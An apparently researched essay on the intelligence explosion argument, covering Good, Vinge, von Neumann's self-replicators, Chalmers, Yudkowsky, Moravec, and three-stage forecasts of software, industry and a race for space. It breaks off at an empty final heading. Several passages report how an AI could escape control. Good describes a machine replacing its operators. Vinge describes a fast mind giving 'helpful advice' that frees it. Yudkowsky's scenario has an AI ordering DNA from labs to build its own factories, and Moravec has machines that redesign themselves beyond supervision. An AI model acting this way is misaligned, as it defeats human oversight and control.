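# Self-Improving Machines and the Colonisation of Space: The Intelligence Explosion Argument

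## What the argument says and where it comes from

The intelligence explosion argument is a forecast of what would follow if machines became better than people at designing machines. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability caused by machines improving the design of machines. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. In the popular version, the machines also acquire an industry of their own, leave the Earth and eventually settle the galaxy. Set out in full, this version has six steps.

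1. People build a machine that designs machines better than they can.
2. That machine builds a better successor, meaning the next system in the chain, whether a new machine or an improved version of the old one.
3. The process repeats, and each round takes less time than the one before.
4. The machines build their own factories and power supply.
5. They spread through the solar system.
6. They spread through the galaxy.

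The list combines two ideas with separate histories. The first half describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which helps build the next. The term applies whether or not progress accelerates. The second half requires a self-replicator, a machine or factory that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy.

### The chain of designers

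The worry that people are building their own replacements is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 described machines as the "successors" that humanity was creating for itself. Butler still had people building the machines, but in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not presume to guess.

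Good's argument is only a few lines long, and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

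The definition supports a chain of improvements but sets no minimum size for them. Suppose each machine is more capable than the last by 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain continuing to halve. Every machine in the series is a better designer than its maker, but none is ever more than 22 per cent more capable than the first. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about returns to research, meaning how much additional progress a given increase in research effort produces.

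Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is often left out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, ends its quotation just before it. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a passage from 1959 in which Good already described the explosion, thought it might end in utopia or in extermination, and considered it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was explaining that an off switch might not help because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

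The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added a claim about speed to Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the result a singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

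He supported the speed-up with an analogy. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. The analogy gives some reason to expect a jump when a new kind of problem-solver appears, but much less reason to expect the tenth generation of machines to take less time to develop than the ninth, since both are the same kind of problem-solver.

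Vinge himself described how the runaway might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, hardware progress would level off before machines matched the brain, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway. He was more pessimistic than Good about controlling superintelligent machines. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" for them that would also set it free.

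Vinge's essay barely mentions space. Vinge remarked that science-fiction writers had once placed galactic empires in a post-human future and now had to place even interplanetary ones there. He did not explain how machines would get that far.

### The machine that copies itself

That account grew out of work on self-reproduction that the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann began in the late 1940s. He reasoned that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must hold a full description of the product and the rules for assembling it. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than its parent, yet living things have grown more complex over time. His explanation, given in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, was that the making of machines by machines is degenerative below a critical size but can become "explosive" above it, with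 each machine producing others more complex than itself. Muehlhauser quotes these lectures as a near-statement of the intelligence explosion.

He backed this with a design. As Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines, it has three working units and an information tape. The building unit reads a tape and constructs whatever machine the tape describes. The copying unit duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The control unit runs the other two in turn:

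- it has the copying unit duplicate the tape;
- it has the building unit construct a machine from the instructions;
- it attaches a spare copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it.

If the tape describes the three units, they build a second complete machine with its own tape. The tape is used once as instructions and once as text to copy, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions that contain descriptions of themselves. The tape can also describe an extra device. All later copies inherit any chance change to that part of the tape, so descendants can do things their ancestors could not.

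The design shows that self-reproduction, even with increasing complexity, involves no logical contradiction, but it shows little about the engineering. Von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of ready-made parts floating within reach and, as Taylor and Dorin note, left out fuel, energy and any means of repair. He died in 1957 with the work unfinished. In his simplest worked-out model, a grid of cells on a plane, one machine and its tape would have needed about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer for four decades.

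Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed using his machines for interstellar exploration. They object to the name "von Neumann probe", now common for a spacecraft carrying a self-replicator that builds more probes where it lands. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first such proposal in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib imagined machines that build copies of themselves from interstellar gas each time they have travelled a set distance, and he asked what would happen if they began to mutate. Taylor and Dorin, in a later chapter, *More Recent Developments*, trace the idea of self-reproducing spacecraft back to the scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929.

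The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous from 1980 onwards. He argued that one self-replicator landing in another planetary system would let its owners use all of that system's resources, and that it would never become obsolete because they could radio it the plans for the latest devices. Tipler used this to argue that no other intelligent species exists, because if one did, its probes should already be here.

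Self-replicating probes do not need to be cleverer than the ones that built them, since identical copies can fill a galaxy. A machine can also design more intelligent successors without being able to manufacture them. Self-replication and self-improvement therefore don't imply each other, but writers have long combined them. John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", which Taylor and Dorin discuss in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, features machines that reproduce and design themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec later forecast that real machines would do both. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark described a variant in which probes set up a superintelligent AI on a distant planet and the AI then constructs human colonists there, which Taylor and Dorin consider barely credible.

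### How things grow

Much of the disagreement over the six steps is about the shape of a curve. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and are still equal after the first year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential: double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

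Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps a constant percentage rate, such as 100 per cent a year. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is an extreme case that reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but if each round brought an equal improvement in less time than the last, the growth would be super-exponential.

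Two measures of time are also easy to confuse. Generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes, from one system to its working successor. Doubling time is how long a quantity such as capability, or the number of robots, takes to double. If each generation multiplies capability by a factor *g*, then

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln *g*.

If a new generation arrives every year and each is 40 per cent more capable than the last, capability doubles in about two years. If generations arrive every six months but each gains only 10 per cent, doubling takes more than three and a half years. Progress can therefore slow even as successors arrive sooner, so more frequent new models are not by themselves evidence of an explosion. Similarly, starting from one factory, the number of working factories doubles every year if each builds one copy a year and keeps running, but stays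 at one if each wears out after building a single copy.

### One curve or several

In the popular version, all six steps form a single accelerating process. The word "generation" makes the steps easier to treat as one, because it can mean a new design in a laboratory, a new factory on the ground or a new probe at another star, even though different things limit the pace of each.

In the laboratory, the pace of improvement depends on returns to research (whether a better designer can still find better designs) and generation time (how long each design takes to build and test). Once the machines need factories, the pace also depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicator can supply without imports. If a factory can make 99 per cent of its own mass, a thousand copies still need imports equal to the mass of ten whole factories. If those imports are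 advanced chips, the new industry can grow only as fast as the existing chip industry can supply them. How high closure could go is still in dispute, and *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) is among the recent sceptical papers.

Within the solar system, voyages take months or years however intelligent the passengers are. Between the stars, travel speed also limits how fast the number of machines can grow. Arbib's probes form a sphere that expands at a fixed speed with a constant density of machines inside it, so their number grows with the cube of the time elapsed, which is slower than exponential growth. After 100 years of expansion, the sphere takes another 26 years to double in volume; after 1,000 years, it takes another 260. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million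 years to cross it. The process may start with super-exponential growth, but once travel speed limits it, the percentage growth rate falls every year.

The argument also depends on assumptions about control and motive, which growth curves don't show. Good's docility condition covered only the first machine, but the full argument needs to explain who or what directs the later ones. It also needs a reason for the machines to travel into space. Tipler's probes travel because a civilisation sends them, whereas in the popular version the machines go of their own accord, usually for no stated reason.

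Different answers on these points lead to three views. On the single-explosion view, the decisive step comes when machines become better designers than humans, because far more capable machines would then quickly solve the problems of manufacturing and spaceflight. Expansion into space would be a continuation of the same event.

On the three-stage view, software improves first. An industrial explosion follows, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. Large-scale expansion into space comes last. Each stage has its own limits and doubling time, so one can grow rapidly while the next has barely begun.

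On the slow-down view, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and experiments, chip production and construction still take time that intelligence cannot remove. Machines that help design machines would then bring progress, perhaps a lot of it, without causing an intelligence explosion.

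## The case for a single explosion that carries machines into space

On the single-explosion view, everything that happens after the first superhuman machine designer is built follows from having better designers. The philosopher David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, made the most careful arguments for runaway growth in intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a fuller account of how machine industry would then leave the Earth.

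### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's short passage as an argument with three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls this AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

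Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long periods deliberately. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it was more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. First, the brain is a machine, so a close enough simulation of it should behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ought to manage it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Only creatures on planets where intelligence evolved can ask how hard it was to evolve, so its appearance on Earth may reveal little about the odds.

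The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Even a perfect brain simulation would only match a human, but developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it further. Chalmers calls a method that can be improved in this way extendible, and he expects that AI will either come from such a method or help people find one.

The third premise, which contains the explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose every system can design a successor at least δ times as capable as itself, where δ is a fixed ratio greater than one. After *n* generations, capability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Reaching 100 times the starting level then takes at most ln 100 / ln δ generations, rounded up, which is 49 if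 each gains 10 per cent. The thesis has to hold only up to that level, so physical limits above it do not affect the argument. The argument fails if the gains keep halving, as in the series described earlier.

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious objection of this kind. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped invent the computer, while most people design nothing of comparable importance. This is suggestive, but it compares the usefulness of people's inventions. The thesis concerns whether a cleverer designer can make a cleverer designer, which the example does not show because Turing's machines were not better at computer science than he was.

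A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences illustrated the difficulty with a parallel argument. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers replies that the human brain may limit what any pupil can learn, while AI design may have no such limit. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on facts about how hard minds are to improve. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on those facts, since he thought his case might largely depend on them.

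Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity to create other intelligent systems. War, disaster and shortage of resources are situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters, which he considers the most likely, include a ban on the research, a loss of interest in it, or a decision by AI+ systems that creating successors is against their interests. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+ systems, and thinks these systems would probably find ways to exploit more.

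### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Chalmers's thesis leaves open how large the gains are and how long each one takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats both as a problem of investment. An AI uses its intelligence to obtain better algorithms, faster processors or more computing power, which give it more intelligence to use for further improvements. He calls the resulting gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates them with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942.

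In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction grows exponentially if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the Chicago experiment *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not grow without them. If *k* had been slightly higher, so that it was 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone (those released immediately), the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast to control.

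Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the prompt case, with *k* well above one, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He points out that an investment returning 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting. Compounded hourly for a year, it grows more than 6,000-fold. In his scenario, an AI might take years or seconds to reach superintelligence once sustained self-improvement begins, and he does not claim to know which.

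Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take even ten times as long. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and he judges that humans get more than four times the practical benefit. Natural selection produced these gains without getting any better at design. If a process of fixed ability could keep making substantial gains, he argues, one whose ability rises with every gain should make them faster and faster. Humans, by contrast, invented farming, science and computers with much the same brain, and could not use these inventions to enlarge it or speed it up.

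Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". He also attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms rather than to size, so the evidence supports large returns to better design more than to extra hardware. The fossil record can show that intelligence did not become sharply harder to increase up to the human level, but the argument depends on what happens above that level, which the record does not cover.

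Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to computer chips. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public, once showed him a chart on which computing power kept doubling at its historical rate long after machines had overtaken the brain. When Yudkowsky asked why the rate would stay the same, Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because human engineers had set the old pace and much faster engineers should beat it. People who agree that machines will improve themselves can therefore still disagree about whether this will speed up progress or only keep it at its historical rate.

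### Replies to the proposed bottlenecks

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, instead examines what could stop an intelligence explosion. It assumes that someone has already built a machine that can understand its own design and hold a job in an AI laboratory. It defines an explosion as a rise from there to between 100 and 1,000 times human level, even if that takes a century. Most of the obstacles it considers come from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg.

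| Proposed bottleneck | Reply |
|---|---|
| Slow economic growth or lack of investment | Once such a machine exists, governments and companies will compete to fund it |
| Slow experiments | Cleverer researchers will find faster experiments |
| Software too complex to improve | The machine can leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Too little hardware | A machine that needs a supercomputer slows only the early phase, because hardware gets cheaper |
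| Limited bandwidth | Separate machines can divide up the research, and each can run much faster before its internal connections limit it |
| Delays from the speed of light | Nerve signals are so slow that there is room for a thousandfold speed-up first |
| Human thought depends on quantum computing | There is no evidence for this, and it would only cause a delay while engineers built quantum computers |

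Copying is central to the reply about hardware. A human expert takes decades to train, but an AI that had mastered a field could be copied any number of times as soon as there were machines to run the copies.

The hardest objection to answer is that the speed of experiments limits research. Loosemore observes that companies complain that good researchers are expensive and scarce, not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same moment, so more intelligence should still speed up research.

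That argument is persuasive about the next few steps, but much less so about a factor of 1,000. Take a project with nine months of thinking and one month of unavoidable waiting. Thinking 1,000 times faster shortens it from ten months to just over one, nearly all of it waiting. To go much faster, the machines would have to shorten the wait as well. The article partly acknowledges this when it suggests that a thousand years of new technology might arrive in one year, assuming the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant limit within that range.

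Several of the other replies rely on faster processors, based on silicon's speed advantage over nerve cells. But the first human-level AI will presumably already run on silicon, and may have needed much of that advantage to reach human level. Better hardware also requires laboratories and factories, which would bring back the delay that Yudkowsky wanted his AI to avoid. The software and hardware accounts are strongest together, because better hardware can continue the process if software stops improving, and better software can continue it while new hardware is being built. A sceptic then has to explain why both routes would slow down before machines far surpass us.

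### Moravec's robots and their departure from Earth

Moravec's forecast in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) begins with four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. He measured their computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Forecast period | Computing power (MIPS) | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving about, finding and handling everyday objects |
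| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning, and designing its own successors |

Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain. He estimated that matching the retina's edge and motion detection would take a billion computations per second, and that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion, or 10 million MIPS. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the forecast, gives the fourth generation 30 million MIPS instead of 3 million. The larger number fits his assumption that computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, or roughly thirtyfold per decade.

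Computing power has followed his timetable more closely than robots have. Desktop processors reached 1,000 MIPS around 2000, but no mass-produced robot of the following decade could clean a house, cook a meal and tune a car. He thought learning robots might become the largest industry on Earth by the time the third generation arrived, but they are nowhere near that. Software that converses and writes programs reached the public first. This fits his observation that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and grasping, but not his belief that robotics would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems.

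These missed predictions are stronger evidence against his dates for robotics than against the explosion. In his forecast, the generations arrive at even intervals because people and steadily improving computers produce them. Only the fourth generation would design its own successors, and the date he predicted for it has not yet arrived.

Moravec argues that economic pressures will push industry into space. He expects fully automated companies to do nearly all productive work by about 2050, while humans keep the vote and live on the taxes these companies pay. In his scenario, voters tax large and dangerous facilities heavily, but competition for customers forces each company to run ever bigger research projects. Space offers room, sunlight and freedom from those taxes, and its vacuum suits electronics far better than living bodies. A company sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where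 it grows by processing local material, and the new research division radios its product designs back to Earth.

In Moravec's scenario, some of these divisions outlive their parent companies from about 2100. People who have turned themselves into machines join them, having given up the right to live on Earth. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". No voters supervise them, and the laws built into the former companies constrain them less as they redesign themselves. Some Exes stay and defend territory around the Sun, while others move on to nearby stars. If any fall behind, a neighbour may take them apart and reuse their matter, energy and useful ideas. Competition therefore favours those that get the most thought out of a given amount of matter, and Moravec expects the process to continue until machines have turned "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought". Kurzweil goes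 further and expects intelligence to saturate the universe.

Unlike the popular version, this story gives the machines a reason to leave, but the reason is fragile because it depends on human tax policy. Moravec himself says that communities will learn to keep taxes modest so that companies don't move away. Taxes are no longer necessary to his account once independent machines are competing beyond Earth, but it still requires a reason for them to go there in the first place.

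### From better minds to physical power

The explosion can carry machines into space only if the ability that improves itself also improves practical engineering. Chalmers allows for this. He suggests that one capacity, such as programming, might amplify itself from generation to generation, while others, such as doing science or waging war, would explode only as far as they are correlated with it. He thinks there will be enough correlation to make the explosion interesting, but calls its extent an open question. He does not try to show that it covers mining, manufacturing or spaceflight.

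Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI could turn its intelligence into physical capability. In his scenario, the AI works out how chains of amino acids fold into proteins, then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which it then uses to build faster processors and other advanced equipment. From then on it needs no human industry. The scenario assumes that an AI with a great advantage in thinking could use existing technology to gain a similar advantage in controlling matter.

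Part of the route to molecular factories in Yudkowsky's scenario now exists. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single-protein structures, but no molecular factories followed. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, while his scenario has a superintelligence using the knowledge, so this doesn't refute him. It does show that predicting a protein's shape was not the main obstacle. Designing proteins that work together as a factory is a separate problem that involves making and testing things.

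Yudkowsky argues more generally that a rational agent looks for ways round obstacles. Ruling out one route to physical power therefore does not rule out the others, and a superintelligence may find one that no human has thought of. It would also have a motive, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, whether that is a flourishing intergalactic civilisation or filling space with giant cheesecakes. The argument is a fair warning against declaring something impossible, but it is weak as a forecast because it does not show how long the unknown route would take, and a single rapid explosion depends on that time being short.

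His scenario stops at molecular factories because he thinks growth beyond them makes little difference to present-day policy. The case for further growth therefore depends on Moravec's seed colony. Moravec says the colony could grow to "almost arbitrary size", but not how much it would weigh, which parts it would have to import or how long it would take to build a second one.

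## The case for three stages: software, industry, space

The three-stage view is based on how long construction takes, which Moravec left out. Its supporters expect machines to improve machines through several separate feedback loops, the slowest of which depend on mines and factories.

### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide AI development into three loops.

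- **Software.** AI systems devise better training methods, training data and other techniques, which produce better AI systems.
- **Chip technology.** AI systems take over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips then make better AI possible.
- **Chip production.** Robots mine the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories. The extra chips allow more and better AI systems, which design better robots.

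Their common measure is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough, for each loop on its own.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
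| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy collected on Earth |

Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can fine-tune a finished one much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but at recent growth rates it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If a factory takes three years to build, the software loop could run twelve times before the first new factory opens. Davidson and colleagues expect better AI to shorten all these delays.

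They also expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the same order. AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research is more varied, depends on physical experiments, and relies on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass on to their apprentices. Chip production also requires skilled robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Each loop would keep running after the next one started, and might speed up again as a result, since new chips make new software possible.

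### Speed and staying power

A loop with a short delay can still slow down. Progress accelerates only if doubling the loop's inputs more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then draws on more than twice the resources and takes less time.

For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range extends well below and above one, they put the chance of acceleration at about even. History looks more favourable for chips, where each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, so the figure overstates what extra thinking alone would achieve. It should also fall as chips approach physical limits.

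The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in robot design would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became harder to extract at least as quickly as designs improved. Davidson and colleagues think innovation would outpace scarcity, as it has in the past.

The slower the loop, therefore, the more likely it is to accelerate rather than run down. Combining the loops raises the estimated chance of acceleration to about 75 per cent for software and chip technology, and about 90 per cent for all three. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, which probably makes them most overoptimistic for chip production, because mines and factories need land and permits and are hard to hide.

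### How far each loop could run

The trillionfold estimate for software combines a 100,000-fold gain from matching the brain's learning efficiency with a ten-millionfold gain from exceeding it. Davidson and colleagues derive the first figure by supposing that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ computing operations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. They are very uncertain about the second. For chip technology, they expect about a hundredfold improvement from present methods. The full millionfold improvement requires chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary irreversible computing must use.

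The calculation includes space as an extension of chip production. Once factories had used the energy available on Earth, collecting all the Sun's output would allow another billionfold increase.

A billionfold increase in computing might improve capability less than one would expect. In recent years, a jump like the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship held, software could supply about four such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production on Earth nearly two more. Using the Sun's entire energy output would add three. That energy could also run a billion times as many copies of each system, so space might matter more for the number of machines than for how clever each one is.

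### Why industry would start later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse place a technology explosion between the growth of AI and the growth of industry. They argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their calculation allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. They estimate that compressing a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement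 to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of 1,000.

That margin is less reassuring for industry than for science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the overall pace is an average, so mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics barely progressed. But factories need progress in materials, machinery and robotics, where researchers have to build and test things. They reply that simulations could replace many physical tests, including in robotics and materials science, and that AI could plan the remaining experiments far more carefully. Those experiments would still take time.

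An industrial explosion would follow once robots could do nearly all skilled manual labour. Until now, machines have needed people to operate, supervise or repair them, so a shortage of workers has eventually limited how much adding machines could increase output. Robots that did this work would remove that limit, and output might double every few years or even months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Better AI should improve robot control, but robots also have to become cheap, and prices tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Over nearly half a century from 1976, solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper per watt while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, so the price fell by roughly a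 quarter with each doubling of capacity.

Robots could move down such a curve much faster. AI systems could design them and direct the human workers who assembled the first ones, and anyone who automated manual work could make a fortune. The industrial explosion would still start later than the software one, because its early rounds would depend on existing factories and human labour, whereas an improved algorithm can spread to every computer in a data centre at once. But it need not be smaller, because industry has so much unused energy and material to draw on.

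### The race beyond Earth

An industrial explosion would also give people a reason to expand into space other than the taxes in Moravec's story. Countries and companies would want to reach energy and materials there before their rivals did. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a race for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring. A leading country or company could install huge solar farms in space while the law was still unclear, and might then be difficult to dislodge. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work on a legal framework for property claims to begin early.

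Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how such a race could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. If everyone stayed on Earth, its progress would slow as it approached the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. But if it first claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it would keep most of the wealth even after its rivals had matched its technology.

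In a podcast discussion, Forethought (2026) lists four possible advantages of moving first into the solar system.

- **Orbital slots.** The most useful orbits have limited room, and early arrivals could fill them.
- **Chances to iterate.** A country that launches more often can test more designs and correct more mistakes.
- **Space robotics.** Experience with robots in orbit would help with building and repairing industry there.
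- **Mass that never leaves Earth.** A mine and factory on an asteroid could enlarge themselves from local material, while a newcomer still had to pay to launch everything.

Launch capacity is already very uneven. One possibility discussed is that SpaceX will give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's capacity once its large Starship rocket is in service.

Using local material gives a colony an advantage that compounds over time. If two colonies start at the same size and double every year, one that starts four years earlier will always be sixteen times larger. To match it, the later colony would have to start at sixteen times the size. But factories on Earth can grow the same way. A rival able to build self-expanding industry in space could probably build it on Earth too, and would have good reason not to wait four years. The lead that matters is in industrial growth as a whole,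 and one country may have secured it before anyone leaves Earth.

The economy on Earth would grow a great deal, which could let a leading bloc pull further ahead. A 100,000-fold expansion of chip production amounts to about seventeen doublings. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and an annual growth rate of 5 per cent, while the rest of the world starts at 3.3 per cent, the bloc's share rises to 67 per cent after ten years and 92 per cent after nineteen. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60 per cent.

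This model has no trade between the two sides and no copying. Since other countries can trade with each other, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, but sees copying as a bigger obstacle. Countries that are behind can take apart a robot or train their own models on a foreign AI's answers. The leader's companies would also want to sell their technology abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading.

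The objection that the contest will be decided on Earth first is therefore strong if technology spreads slowly. If technology spreads quickly, no one dominates on Earth, and the race for space could matter more. But rapid copying would also help latecomers in space. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of space resources unless the first arrivals could exclude others. Forethought leaves open whether they could.

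It would be hard to keep rivals out of space early on. Forethought's 2026 discussion covers whether the United States could do so, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. A colony that still imported its chips from Earth would be exposed to all of these. Some latecomers could also gain an advantage by building closer to the Sun. In a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting solar collectors that together capture much of a star's output, the inner collectors can shade the outer ones, so early arrivals would have to defend the inner orbits as well as their own.

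The same discussion raises the opposite possibility, that a lead in space might make up for China pulling ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion. This seems most plausible if the space industry can already build most of what it needs. Until then, it would depend on Earth for chips, rockets and replacement parts, so the country with the stronger economy on Earth could probably overtake the early leader in space.

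Some computing may move into orbit well before industry does. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* examines plans by several large technology companies and quotes Elon Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Solar panels in suitable orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. The economics depend on Starship bringing launch costs down towards $100 a kilogram. Such data centres would still need chips made in factories on Earth.

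### Where the two views meet

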